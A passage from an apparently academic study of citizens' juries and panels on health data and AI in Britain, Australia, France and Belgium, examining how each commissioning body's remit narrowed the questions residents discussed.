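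It appeared two years late, in July 2023. NHS England's *Value Sharing Framework for NHS data partnerships* (2023) has four principles:

- The cost of access should not prevent good uses of data.
- The NHS will always charge a fee, so as to recover its costs.
- The fee should depend on how the partner uses the data, whatever type of organisation the partner is.
- The NHS should share in the value that its data helps to create.

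NHS England made the principles compulsory only in certain national programmes, such as its secure platforms for research data, and strongly recommended them elsewhere.

Before publication it hired the research company Britain Thinks to test them with the public through an online survey of 2,000 people and three deliberative workshops. About 70% of those surveyed thought it appropriate for the NHS to recover the costs of access, and 70% thought the same of taking a share of revenue. Workshop participants mostly agreed about revenue but struggled to explain why a share was fair, which suggests that their support was real but not well developed. Some wanted companies to pay more because they could afford to. The framework only partly allows this, since the NHS may charge more for a commercial use but should not routinely set higher prices for commercial partners.

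By this stage the exercise was much closer to market research than to a jury, because NHS England already had its principles and wanted to know whether people found them clear and acceptable. The subject had also narrowed. When jurors discussed fairness, they included openness and a public voice, but the four principles are about money and access, and none gives patients a part in approving an agreement. Understanding Patient Data called the result a big step forward because earlier guidance had asked only for "fair" terms, but it warned that hospitals might still value similar data very differently.

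It is unclear how much of the framework came from the juries. NHS England credits its centre's experience, examples from abroad and wide consultation, and does not name *Foundations of Fairness* among its sources. But in 2021 the centre's staff had described the framework as part of their response to *Foundations of Fairness*. Most likely, the juries helped to put fair terms on the centre's agenda, and officials then worked out the content with the organisations that would have to use it.

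### The National Data Guardian and later NHS exercises

Caldicott held her post without statutory powers until Parliament passed the Health and Social Care (National Data Guardian) Act 2018. The Act allows the Guardian to publish guidance on the processing of health and adult social care data in England, and public bodies in those fields must have regard to it. This remit is narrow even for a data regulator, and the Guardian's 2021 public dialogue stayed close to it. Participants considered what counts as a public benefit when organisations use health and care data for planning, research or innovation. The Guardian then issued guidance to help organisations judge such benefits. This is perhaps the clearest case of a statute shaping the question put to the public, although the Guardian also had guidance to write, as the ICO did in 2019.

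The Guardian also co-commissioned three juries in 2021 on emergency uses of data during the Covid-19 pandemic. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens' Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* reports that each jury had 18 members and that all three examined the same three data-sharing schemes. Temporary legal powers had allowed the NHS to introduce these schemes quickly, without public consultation. The juries let the NHS find out whether people approved of the schemes before any objection on the scale of care.data.

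The NHS AI Lab and Sciencewise, a government-backed programme for public dialogue on science, commissioned four online workshops with the same 47 people over three weeks. According to Ipsos' *Understanding how the public feel decisions should be made about access*, participants compared ways of deciding who may use personal health data for AI research. The discussion was about access to the data rather than broader questions about AI.

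Later engagement has kept much the same order of priorities. NHS England began a national series of deliberations in 2024, again on how the health service uses patients' data. In the north-west, a regional NHS programme brought together conversation cafés, survey evidence and a residents' assembly on data and AI in the Liverpool area. Data into Action's *Public and patient perspectives on non-traditional health data uses* lists the training and testing of AI systems alongside access for companies and the linking of NHS records to other information. This treats an AI developer as one more applicant for the records, which is sensible for the organisation that holds them but leaves little opportunity to discuss what the finished system will do.

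### An Australian jury with no service behind it

Researchers at the University of Wollongong held a national citizens' jury on medical AI in March and April 2023. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded it through a grant to study the ethics of AI in diagnosis and screening. The researchers did not run hospitals and were not preparing official guidance. If the British exercises focused on data because the NHS holds data and needs permission to use it, this jury should have had a different agenda.

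*Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) describes the jury's design. A recruitment agency, the Sortition Foundation, wrote to 6,000 households picked at random from a postal database. An algorithm then chose a group of volunteers that matched the population by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. This method is closer to a true lottery than the British one of 2019, which relied on advertisements. The jurors spent 15 days online, watching videos from experts and exchanging views, and then met in Sydney for three days to write their recommendations. Twenty-eight people completed the process.

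The organisers asked the jurors "under what circumstances, if any," Australia's health systems should use AI "to detect or diagnose disease". The words "if any" allowed the jurors to reject its use entirely, an option *Foundations of Fairness* had not offered. Because the question was about using AI on patients, they could also discuss its accuracy, its mistakes and how well it worked for different groups.

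The jurors accepted AI in diagnosis subject to conditions, and wanted an overarching charter to govern its use. Their other recommendations covered bias, patients' rights and choices, the training of clinicians, the evaluation of AI systems and the handling of data. Participants in smaller dialogue groups held by the same team also supported AI under proper control. Frost, Aquino and colleagues report in *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that these participants opposed systems that would reduce contact with doctors or take decisions out of clinicians' hands.

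The organisers' assessment of their own jury shows that independence from the health service had drawbacks. They checked the jury against 77 criteria and found evidence that it met 67. Three of the four assessors had helped to run the jury, so the total deserves some caution. They saw room for improvement in how they had involved decision-makers and in how clearly they had told jurors what would happen to the recommendations. They had also faced a trade-off, because bringing in policy experts makes a jury more relevant to government but can compromise the neutrality of its question. One of the three criteria they failed was public disclosure of everyone who had influenced the design, which an outsider would need to trace an agenda to its source.

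The British juries on fair terms had nearly the opposite strengths. An official unit was waiting for their advice, but the question put to them excluded the most awkward answer.

Two earlier Australian juries, held without NHS involvement, complicate the comparison. Researchers asked them about sharing government-held health data with private companies, a subject close to that of *Foundations of Fairness*. *Sharing administrative health data with private industry* defines those companies as makers of medicines and medical devices, and excludes health insurers and marketing firms. This kept the task manageable but removed the recipients that many people would fear most. The choice of subject suggests that concern about companies and patient data is common across health policy and research, and does not depend on the duties of one commissioner.

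### Which risks came within the questions

The exercises differ most in the harms that a participant could raise and still be answering the question.

| Exercise | What participants considered | Risks within the question | Risks outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Foundations of Fairness* juries | How existing data partnerships could operate fairly | Unfair profit, secrecy, benefits that miss some patients | Whether to have partnerships at all; the safety of the resulting products |
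| NHS AI Lab dialogue | How to decide who gets access to data for AI research | Misuse of records, unaccountable decisions about access | How well the AI works once a hospital uses it |
| NHS England workshops | Whether the draft commercial principles were clear and acceptable | Prices that are too low, or too high for small organisations | Errors and bias in AI systems |
| Australian jury | When, if ever, to use AI to detect or diagnose disease | Wrong diagnoses, unequal performance, loss of clinicians' judgement | AI outside diagnosis, including general-purpose systems |

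The Australian researchers addressed the safety of medical AI directly, while the three British exercises in the table approached it only through data. A commissioner without a service to run therefore produced a different agenda, but one still limited to medicine. A medical research council also has a remit, and it had approved a project on diagnosis and screening well before anyone recruited jurors. The question was narrow even though no particular decision was pending, so a pending decision cannot be the whole explanation for narrow questions.

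None of the four questions covered frontier risks, such as the possibility that AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Public health agencies would be more natural commissioners for that subject than hospitals or the keepers of medical records. The Australians came closest when they considered who has the last word on a diagnosis. The dialogue groups gave a firm answer to that question, which concerns human control on the scale of one patient and one doctor.

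The Australian jury's funding had fixed its general subject long before the jurors met, and a researcher cannot easily spend a grant for diagnosis on questions about the future of humanity. The omission is therefore probably no more significant because of the jury's timing, although the jurors met in the weeks when newspapers around the world were covering an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

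## City governments and police bodies

A city government has a much wider range of duties than a data regulator or a health service. It may house people, collect their rubbish, assess their benefit claims and run cameras in their streets, and it keeps records on all of this. It can therefore decide which AI products to buy and on what terms, which of its data they may use, and whether an official or a machine handles a resident's application. But it cannot decide how companies develop the models behind those products. When Montpellier's city government, in southern France, became uneasy about ChatGPT in spring 2023, it could forbid its staff to use the chatbot but had no power over how OpenAI trained the next version.

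Cities also have limited influence as customers, as Manu Reynaud, Montpellier's deputy mayor for digital affairs, told a Paris city hearing in September 2024. He said that each authority deals separately with a few software firms that face little competition (Ville de Paris, *Paris, l'IA et la participation citoyenne*, hearing transcript, 2024).

If a public body's remit determines what it asks residents, a city will probably ask about more subjects than a data regulator does, but mainly about AI that the city itself uses.

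### Camden: a charter for the council's own data

The council of Camden, a borough in central London, brought together 19 residents on three Saturdays in September and October 2021. It wanted to know what they thought of its use of data, and to agree on a Data Charter, a set of principles for that use. Involve, the participation charity that designed the panel and led its sessions, writes that the council handed the drafting of the charter to residents. The Alan Turing Institute provided expert support.

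The council also consulted residents more widely about particular uses of their data. One was an index of residents' records, which helps staff check applications for disabled parking badges, schools and council housing. In *Have your say on how Camden uses your data*, the council asked whether this was "a correct use of your data" and which principles a charter should contain. It also consulted residents on linking NHS and social care records and choosing sites for electric car charging points, according to its *Camden publishes Data Charter promising safer and ethical use of data*.

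Camden Council's Data Charter took effect in January 2022, according to *How ordinary residents are creating Camden Council's Data Charter*, by LOTI, an innovation body for London's councils. A year later, a second panel of about 20 residents spent three days reviewing the charter. This time the case studies covered both data and AI systems, according to the council's *Camden updates Data Charter promising ethical use of and accessible communications* (2023). The panel's work led to an eighth principle, on communications and accessibility. The council then said in *Our commitments to the Data Charter* that it would move from residents' panels to less formal engagement.

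The Localism Act probably allowed Camden to ask its residents about frontier AI, so legal limits on the council's remit probably do not explain why it chose a narrower subject. It seems to have chosen that subject because it held the data and needed residents' trust. Its *Data Charter* says the council wants to be "a responsible custodian of data".

The funding also suggests that the commissioner's own work explains what each deliberation covered. Camden Council's *Developing the Data Charter* names the Wellcome Trust as a part-funder, without giving a sum. Wellcome also hosted the programme behind the *Foundations of Fairness* juries. Those juries discussed NHS data, whereas Camden's residents discussed parking badges and charging points as well as health records. Each exercise therefore dealt with the records of the public body concerned, although Wellcome supported both. But both were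 about data, so Wellcome's interests may still have influenced the general subject.

### Liverpool: principles for local projects

In 2025 the Liverpool City Region held a larger exercise, with 59 residents from its six local authority areas. They met in person for four days, according to HDR UK's *Liverpool City Region Civic Data Cooperative*. Chwalisz recommends four days as a minimum. The organisers sent invitations by post at random. According to the Liverpool City Region Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation*, they then sought equal numbers of men and women and a spread of ages, ethnic groups, disabilities, incomes and levels of knowledge about AI.

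The cooperative that ran the assembly is a University of Liverpool project funded by the region's Combined Authority, which is led by an elected mayor. The authority has wide economic and social interests, while the cooperative, as commissioner, exists to make better use of data. *Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation* (Beckett and Fryer-Smith, 2025) quotes a stakeholder who described making data "work for people" as a civic duty.

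The organisers of the Liverpool City Region's residents' assembly asked what "trustworthy and beneficial data and AI innovation" would look like for the region. The question is broader than privacy, but it assumes that innovation will go ahead and concerns only one part of England. Public Digital's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly* reports that residents agreed on 11 principles and put public benefit first. They were also concerned about privacy, security, trust and governance, but they evidently did not see AI as mainly a privacy problem.

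Slides by Leeming, one of the organisers, include some wider questions, among them "What kind of future do we want from AI?" and whether "the powerful" are regulating themselves. It is unclear whether residents or organisers first raised these questions. The final product left little room for them because the organisers wanted principles that would inform local projects using data. Rempel, Leeming and colleagues (2025) published the results in *The Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, and organisations in the region are to use the assembly's charter to plan and evaluate projects.

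Rempel's *The Community Charter on Data and AI* describes the charter as a social licence for sharing health and civic data, a licence that care.data had lacked. The University of Liverpool's *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter* likewise lists better data sharing between organisations among its aims. The cooperative wanted to know on what terms residents would let it do its work, and its question suited that purpose.

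### Montpellier: an open question

Montpellier is the best test of whether a city will allow a broader discussion. The metropolitan authority, Montpellier Méditerranée Métropole, commissioned the deliberation there. It joins the city with 30 neighbouring communes and serves about 500,000 people, and it was well aware of the alarm about advanced AI.

Reynaud told the Paris hearing that Montpellier had banned ChatGPT for its staff partly to provoke a political debate. He recalled that Elon Musk was then calling for a six-month halt to AI research for the good of humanity, and that the G7 countries soon set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text or images). The authority consulted local academics and business leaders about its approach and created an advisory committee, whose first recommendation was to hold a citizens' convention.

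Forty residents met for 30 hours over three weekends between November 2023 and February 2024. An independent company chose them by lot, as Le magazine de la Métropole de Montpellier reported in *CO'opérer* (2023). Séverine Saint-Martin, the deputy mayor for democratic renewal, said the organisers wanted equal numbers of women and men and equal numbers from four age groups. She acknowledged that the group was not strictly representative, since people aged 18 to 25 had as many places as those over 60. The organisers excluded people who worked in digital technology so that they would not lead the others.

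The convention's question was "Quelle IA au service des habitants et du territoire ?" (roughly, what kind of AI would serve residents and the area). Cédric Villani, a mathematician and the author of a 2018 parliamentary report on AI, sat on its expert committee. He told the authority's magazine that members would say which uses of AI they wanted the authority to adopt, and that the authority might also take a message into the national or even international debate. On his account, members could have made recommendations about frontier AI.

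The Convention citoyenne de Montpellier's *Quelle intelligence artificielle au service des habitants et du territoire* (2024) contains advice on eight themes, approved by all 40 members. Several themes go well beyond privacy and bias. On the environment, members wanted AI used for climate policy only where its benefits outweighed its carbon footprint and no less harmful method without AI existed. They also recommended second-hand equipment and local data centres.

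Members warned that AI could deprive public employees of meaning and responsibility at work and put them under more pressure. They wanted the authority to train these employees instead of replacing them, and to make their use of AI voluntary where possible. They said much less about jobs elsewhere, apart from asking for more training.

The participants treated democracy as a matter of who controls the authority's AI. They called for an independent ethics committee that included citizens. In a vote, 20 preferred to rely on the committee alone, and 13 also wanted the authority to consult residents directly on sensitive projects. Their recommendations did not address AI's possible effects on elections.

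Members discussed loss of control only on a local scale. In their conclusion, they wrote that AI must remain under human control "in all circumstances", a principle very similar to the one that people who worry about frontier AI start from. Members applied it to how public services deal with residents' applications, where AI could help officials decide but should not decide for them. They also warned officials against becoming dependent on AI and losing the skills to work without it.

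### Why the discussion stayed local

Saint-Martin's evidence in Paris helps to explain this. She said all the debates began with an explanation of the metropolitan authority's powers, which few residents know well. She also thought spending time on ideas that had no effect on policy would frustrate citizens.

At the same hearing, Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist, explained that chatbots have a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly they choose words, so the same question can produce different answers. In her own test, students who had answered questions correctly on paper changed to wrong answers after using ChatGPT. She argued that citizens should understand such things and that researchers needed better ways to measure the effects over time.

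Saint-Martin replied that the convention had assumed the authority would use AI, and had asked how this could help and what to watch out for. It had not considered generative AI as such, or the need to control AI, especially that of the big technology companies. People could discuss the wider risks to society, she said, but those discussions would not lead to immediate action.

This is unusually direct evidence for the remit explanation, because one of the politicians responsible gave that explanation herself. Ignorance of the wider debate cannot explain the omission, since Reynaud traced the convention back to the months of Musk's appeal. But the authority also had a strategy to write, and Saint-Martin pointed out that it had far less time than a national convention. The pending decision and short timetable would have pushed the discussion in the same direction as the remit.

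### What the authority did with the advice

In October 2024 Montpellier's metropolitan and city councils considered a joint data and AI strategy. Montpellier Méditerranée Métropole (2024) summarised it in ten "laws" on subjects including usefulness, privacy, energy use and staff training.

| Subject | What members wanted | What the authority adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | An ethics committee, independent of politics and financial interests, to examine important AI projects in advance | A committee of citizens, academics, associations, companies and local authorities, to give opinions on sensitive projects |
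| Decisions about residents | Humans take responsibility for the final decision | No automated AI decisions that affect individuals |
| Environment | Climate benefits greater than the carbon footprint, and no AI where a less harmful method exists | A check on likely carbon impact before any decision to use AI, with measurement if the impact could be large |
| Public employees | Trials before AI systems go live, and training instead of replacement | Trials with volunteers, and a training plan |

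The rule on automated decisions is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it makes no exceptions. On other points the authority weakened the advice. Members had considered it essential to keep political and financial interests off the ethics committee, but the authority gave seats to companies and local authorities. OIDP's *Citizens' Convention "Montpellier in the Artificial Intelligence era"* (2025), an award entry on the website of an international network for participatory democracy, therefore overstates the case when it claims that the strategy "fully integrated" the recommendations. About 200 staff and others directly involved in local public services also contributed to the strategy, so not every similarity between the two documents shows the convention's influence.

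Members also recommended an ethical label for sensitive AI projects. Devillers thought this dangerous, because a labelled system can later change without the public noticing.

Members' clearest recommendation outside the authority's powers was to add AI to the national curriculum, and they asked the authority to send their advice to the education ministry. Saint-Martin said the authority was working with the state's regional education office on lessons about the use of AI. The city already offered coding in after-school sessions. The ICO had no similar way to act on its jurors' request for public education.

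The city's limited powers prevented it from acting on frontier AI, but members could have used the same route to send ministers a recommendation about it. Those limits therefore do not fully explain why members made no recommendation. They had learned mainly about public services from seven witnesses, most of whom worked for public bodies. One was the director of technology at the CNIL, which had held its own citizens' day in the city in 2017.

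Members could not agree on some subjects, including AI-assisted police cameras. Reynaud said they would have needed more time. Montpellier had already banned face recognition in public places, and the new strategy rules it out for the city's cameras. The authority still plans to use AI on camera footage to manage floods, fires and traffic, and may also use it for parking enforcement and waste collection.

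### How equality law changes the question about face recognition

In Britain, equality law has made face recognition a question of discrimination as well as privacy. Live face recognition software compares the faces of people who pass a camera with those of people the police want to find, and alerts an officer when two faces look sufficiently alike. It may make more mistakes with some groups than with others.

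Suppose, using invented figures, that a police facial recognition system wrongly flags one in every 1,000 white passers-by and three in every 1,000 black passers-by. If 10,000 people from each group walk past, officers will receive 10 false alerts about white people and 30 about black people. Each false alert may lead the police to stop someone who has done nothing wrong, so a technical flaw can result in unequal treatment.

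The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. They must consider the effects of a policy before and during its use, so an authority can break the law even if nobody proves that the policy has harmed a particular group.

South Wales Police broke the public sector equality duty in its use of facial recognition. Its cameras scanned Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, twice, once at a protest. In *Bridges v South Wales Police PSED reflections*, Goulding (2021) counts 70 times the force used the technology. She is a lawyer at Liberty, the civil liberties group that supported his case. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019, but he won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020 (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*).

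*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (Tomlinson, 2020) identifies three failings in the force's use of facial recognition. The force breached the right to private life because its rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, which meant the use was not "in accordance with law". Its data protection assessment was inadequate, and it failed to meet its equality duty.

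The Law Gazette reports that the force had not done enough to make sure the technology was free of racial or gender bias. The manufacturer had not given the force the information it needed, and the force had not tested the software properly. As Goulding explains, the judges did not accept this lack of evidence as an excuse, because the duty required the force to look for evidence. They did not find that the software was biased.

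The ruling gives police forces a strong reason to ask whether any new AI system treats different groups equally. It also suggests why public bodies so often consider privacy and bias before other AI risks. Bridges could sue the police over privacy, data protection and equality, but no comparable law would have let him object that advanced AI might one day escape human control. A public body that wants to avoid losing in court will probably begin with the harms people can sue over. Residents on a citizens' jury can say which uses they would accept, but somebody still has to test the software for bias.

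### Surveys, consultations and the missing equality regulator

The best-known police exercises on face recognition in Britain have been surveys and consultations, not mini-publics. The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent group that advises the mayor's policing office, reported on the technology in 2019. It used a survey of more than 1,000 Londoners, in which 57% found police use acceptable and 83% accepted it for finding serious offenders. The panel advised the Metropolitan Police to proceed only on certain conditions, including evidence that the technology would not lead to racial or gender bias. The panel's members discussed the issue at length, but the Londoners surveyed did not hear witnesses or debate with one another.

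In 2025 Police Scotland, the Scottish Police Authority and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner held a "national conversation" about whether the force should adopt live face recognition. This too was closer to a consultation than a citizens' jury. The Citizens' Biometrics Council did give members of the public time to study and discuss the subject, but a charity ran it, not a police body.

These exercises suggest that police bodies ask about police technology, but not that they commissioned many of the deliberations on AI. The police bodies also had to make a decision about one particular tool, which would explain their questions equally well.

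The case for including equality regulators is weaker still. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the duty that South Wales Police breached, and in August 2025 it got permission to intervene in a court case about the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition. But no equality regulator commissioned the exercises in Camden, Liverpool or Montpellier, the French debate of 2017 or the British juries of 2019. An equality regulator may have held a less well-known jury on AI, but in these cases other bodies put bias on the agenda. Those bodies had to comply with equality or data protection law, or wanted residents to trust their use of AI.

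## When the commissioner deals with security or foreign affairs

Data regulators, hospitals and city councils have no duty to defend a country, so they naturally asked residents about records and services. Security bodies and foreign ministries deal with hostile states, weapons and treaties. If a commissioner's remit determines what it asks, the deliberations they commission should cover AI's possible danger to whole societies as well as its possible unfairness to individuals. This can be checked against a British study of public attitudes to data processing for national security, published in April 2025, and a citizen panel on AI that Belgium's foreign ministry held in early 2024.

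### A British study of intrusion by people and machines

The British study, *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025), comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. Intelligence agencies can now give software many of the analytical tasks that people used to do, and the study examined whether the public finds this more or less intrusive than having a person look at the data.

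The research combined a survey with a citizens' panel. The polling company Savanta interviewed 3,035 UK adults online between 31 October and 25 November 2024 and weighted the answers to match the adult population, according to its *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025). It also interviewed 519 people aged 18 to 24, because an ordinary sample includes too few of them to study closely. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* (2025) reports that Hopkins Van Mil, a company that runs public dialogues, organised the 33-member panel.

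It is less clear that a security body commissioned the study. Savanta names the Alan Turing Institute as its client. Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, chaired the session where the researchers presented their results, which shows that he took an interest but not that his office ordered or paid for the work. The study is therefore best treated as a research institute's project on a subject that matters to him, and it is weaker evidence about commissioners than it would be if his office had set the question.

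### Why a security overseer might ask about privacy

The subject suits the overseer's legal task very well. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, British agencies need warrants for their most intrusive methods, such as intercepting messages or collecting data in bulk. A minister must approve each of these warrants, and then an independent judicial commissioner, who works under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, must review whether the measure is necessary and proportionate and approve the decision. A measure is proportionate if the intrusion is not excessive for what the agency hopes to achieve, and part of the test is whether a less intrusive method would work.

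AI makes intrusion harder to measure. Suppose an agency obtains the travel records of a million people, and an analyst reads only the records of the 50 people software picks out. The operation intrudes on 50 people if intrusion begins when a person looks at a record, but if processing by software counts just as much, it intrudes on a million and the agency needs a far stronger reason. A commissioner who has to approve such operations would benefit from knowing which view the public takes.

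Leveson told the session that AI could allow investigations to cover far more people than before, which raised concerns about "privacy, proportionality and collateral intrusion". Collateral intrusion affects people who are not the target, such as a relative who uses the same phone. His office, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), had worked on the problem for some years. IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page, which covers its expert advisers, lists an October 2021 report on metrics that could help in judging proportionality. The panel intended the report partly as the specification for a research programme. The CETaS study would fit such a programme, but the similar subject does not prove that the report led to the study.

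An overseer of intelligence agencies therefore has a security remit only in a limited sense. Its duty is to restrain the people who look for threats, while ministers and the agencies decide which threats matter most. An agency that makes those decisions might ask the public quite different questions about AI. Someone who had read the Act could probably predict the subject of this commissioner's jury, but the commissioner's field alone would be misleading.

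Other organisers had already linked security with privacy. *Public Feeling on Privacy Security Surveillance* (2015) describes SurPRISE, a study of surveillance technology and privacy that involved 2,000 people from nine European countries, including the UK, and held large citizen summits in 2014. An organiser who takes up security therefore already has a familiar way of discussing it, in which the state's technology protects people but also intrudes on them.

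### What the British public said

The public broadly supported data processing for national security. More people were in favour than against, even for medical data that identified the patient. Support for the police was also high, though slightly lower for regional forces than for the national agencies. People objected to agencies sharing personal data with political parties or companies. Powell and colleagues found significantly less support among young and vulnerable adults, and for uses outside live operations.

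On the study's main question, people did not think that automated processing was inherently less intrusive than processing by a person. Marion Oswald, one of the researchers, said at the launch that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if nobody sees the data. In the travel records example, an agency could not assume that the public would see an intrusion only on the 50 people whose records an analyst had read.

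The panel's members also cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy. Computer Weekly reports that they were particularly concerned about accuracy and fairness and wanted safeguards. This is a useful correction for an overseer whose law focuses on intrusion, because a search that reveals very little about anyone can still lead officers to the wrong person. But these concerns are also about present harms, and the study considered AI only as something that agencies use on the public, not as a danger they might have to protect the public from.

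In the survey, 61% of people said they understood the agencies' work slightly or not at all, and only 7% said they understood it a lot. They considered strong oversight a top priority but knew very little about the oversight that already exists. Powell and colleagues conclude that better public awareness of this oversight would probably increase trust significantly. That may be too optimistic, because it would be difficult to explain the safeguards without mentioning what the agencies do, and Computer Weekly also reports that people become more concerned when they learn about activities such as collecting facial recognition data.

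### A foreign ministry asks about Europe's future

In the first half of 2024, Belgium held the rotating six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, co-ordinated the presidency. The ministry says it had organised a mini-public in 2021, a panel of 50 randomly selected Belgians on how citizens engage with the EU.

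This time it chose AI and hired three firms to run the panel: Glassroots, Missions Publiques and VO Citizen. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes how they recruited participants. In January they sent 16,200 letters to randomly selected addresses and received 1,170 positive replies. Half of the letters went to socially and economically less advantaged people, who are usually less willing to take part. The organisers then selected 60 people who reflected the population in language, region, age, sex and several other respects, but deliberately gave about a third of the places to people under 25. Each received €320, and only three dropped out. People with little schooling were still under-represented.

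The panel met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April 2024. The ministry asked it how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities AI brought to society, and what Europe's political and private bodies should focus on over the next five years. The panel was meant to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029. It could no longer influence the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, because negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023.

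The organisers tried not to impose a frame. They gave no introductory lecture on AI, because they thought it would limit the discussion, and began with demonstrations of 15 applications in fields such as health, defence, job placement and the media. Members then chose their own themes, including work, education, climate, health, democracy, defence, security, and Europe's autonomy and position in the world. Speakers responded to what members had raised. The organisers also left out any description of how AI works, arguing that citizens' expertise in such a panel is "social and human, not technological".

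In April members approved nine texts almost unanimously.

| Subject | What the panel wanted |
|---|---|
| Work | AI that helps employees without replacing them, and training for those whose jobs change |
| Learning | AI in school curricula, public information, and basic skills that people keep in case systems fail |
| Economy and power | Several European companies instead of a few foreign monopolies, and new sources of public revenue |
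| Research | More money for AI in science, and reasons for researchers to stay in Europe |
| Environment | Decisions that weigh an AI system's ecological cost against its value to society |
| Deepfakes and unreliable information | A "high risk" classification in the AI Act, and penalties for illegal deepfakes |
| Europe's position in the world | More investment, a joint cyber defence, and stronger protection of European values |
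| Global agreements | European leadership on rules about ethics, climate impact and social justice |
| Human involvement | People who take part throughout important decisions, especially in medicine and defence |

None of the nine texts is mainly about privacy or bias. Privacy comes up several times, often as a question of foreign power. Members worried that servers abroad held their personal data, and suggested a European search engine and social network so that the data would not go to China or the United States. They also complained that Europe pays three times for foreign AI: it buys the algorithms, member states lose income when AI takes over people's tasks, and the profits go elsewhere.

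The advice on global agreements also suited a foreign ministry. Members knew that European rules alone would not stop other powers from developing AI in ways that conflicted with European values. They proposed that willing countries sign an agreement first and let others join later, as had happened with landmines. A government preparing for talks with 26 others could use that suggestion, whereas a data regulator or a city council could have done very little with it.

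This is good evidence that the agenda changes with the commissioner. Members chose the themes themselves, so the remit influenced the agenda through the wording of the questions and the setting. They knew they were addressing Europe, and the foreign minister opened the first weekend. An earlier Belgian panel on AI under a health ministry, for example, might have had a very different agenda, though members would probably still have discussed jobs and schools.

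### How close the panel came to frontier risk

In the nine texts, members do not discuss AI escaping human control or being misused to cause deaths on a very large scale. Several passages come close to these subjects. The introduction includes a poem by one member, Jonny, who compares AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom and writes that a world without AI is gone. In the text on global agreements, members name nuclear weapons among the problems countries already handle through treaties, but their own treaty proposals cover ethics, climate and inequality.

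Members warned that free access to AI could help unfriendly countries and that AI could assist cyberattacks. They wanted Europe to protect the infrastructure that stores its data. They did not consider, for example, whether an attacker might use AI to develop a biological weapon. Where the phrase "losing control" appears, it refers to Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers and its loss of influence over which products those suppliers develop.

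Members came closest to the issue of human control when they discussed war. They wrote that ultimate responsibility must remain with people, but they could accept a machine's decision if people intervened at the input stage and checked the data it used. This condition is weaker than Montpellier's rule that AI should help officials decide but never decide for them. It makes somebody answerable for an attack without guaranteeing that anyone can stop it. Members also took the optimistic view that AI, being unaffected by emotion, might sometimes choose to stay out of a conflict.

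### The charge of "citizenwashing"

Petit and Oleart (2026), two researchers who attended the panel, are much more critical of it. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that the panel seemed to give citizens a voice but in practice built support for policies the EU already had. They call this "citizenwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their concern for the environment. In citizenwashing, an authority uses a supposedly representative group of people to make its plans look democratic, without really intending to let the group change them.

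Petit and Oleart cite earlier research to argue that large technology companies have lobbied heavily over EU digital policy and shaped it to suit themselves. They also argue, from their own observations, that the organisers steered members towards this policy. If both claims are true, members who approve of investment in AI are lending their authority to what the companies already wanted. They acknowledge that agreement between citizens and the government would not be suspicious by itself.

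They compare the Belgian panel with one that the European Commission held between February and April 2023 on "virtual worlds", computer-generated environments such as the metaverse. Its 150 participants, from across the EU, met for three weekends, one of them online in a virtual world built for the panel. The Commission asked what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". This wording let participants discuss how to develop the technology, but made it hard to discuss whether Europe should want it.

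Petit and Oleart found that this earlier panel gave participants poor information. A committee of experts answered participants' questions alongside a theatre group that improvised comic replies. During the second weekend, a director from the carmaker Renault spoke, and the organisers showed a three-minute promotional film about the company's use of virtual worlds in its factories. Nobody presented a more critical view. At the last weekend, one participant was still asking what the metaverse was. The panel produced 23 recommendations, and more than a quarter concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. Only one called for binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

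In the Belgian case, Petit and Oleart make four main criticisms:

- The organisers treated the development of AI as inevitable and stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China, so members discussed how to develop AI and not whether to.
- The more than 40 experts came largely from research, consulting and business. Critical voices from trade unions and from groups working on data rights and digital justice were missing.
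- After members had criticised AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed the choice of speakers for the last weekend in order to "re-balance" this negative view.
- Moderators limited some discussions as they happened. When a member noted that speakers on defence often mentioned Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians, a moderator cut the comment short and moved on. The expert later briefly acknowledged the point.

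The change of speakers is the most serious of these. Organisers normally balance speakers so that members hear good arguments on different sides. According to Petit and Oleart, no expert had attacked AI directly, and most of the early presentations had been positive. The organisers were therefore correcting the members' opinions rather than a one-sided list of speakers.

The interruption is also relevant to who commissions a deliberation. A foreign ministry can put war on the agenda more easily than a city can, but it also has diplomatic reasons to avoid discussing certain wars. Petit and Oleart do not show that the ministry asked for the interruption, and a moderator short of time might also have interrupted. Still, a broader remit does not necessarily make every subject within it easier to discuss.

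### How strong the evidence is

Petit and Oleart used participant observation. Both attended every session of both panels, took detailed notes and interpreted what they saw. They followed the plenary meetings and as many small groups as they could, talked to organisers, moderators and participants, and compared impressions with other observers. They also listed the experts by type of organisation. One of them sorted the panels' proposals into themes, and the other checked the sorting.

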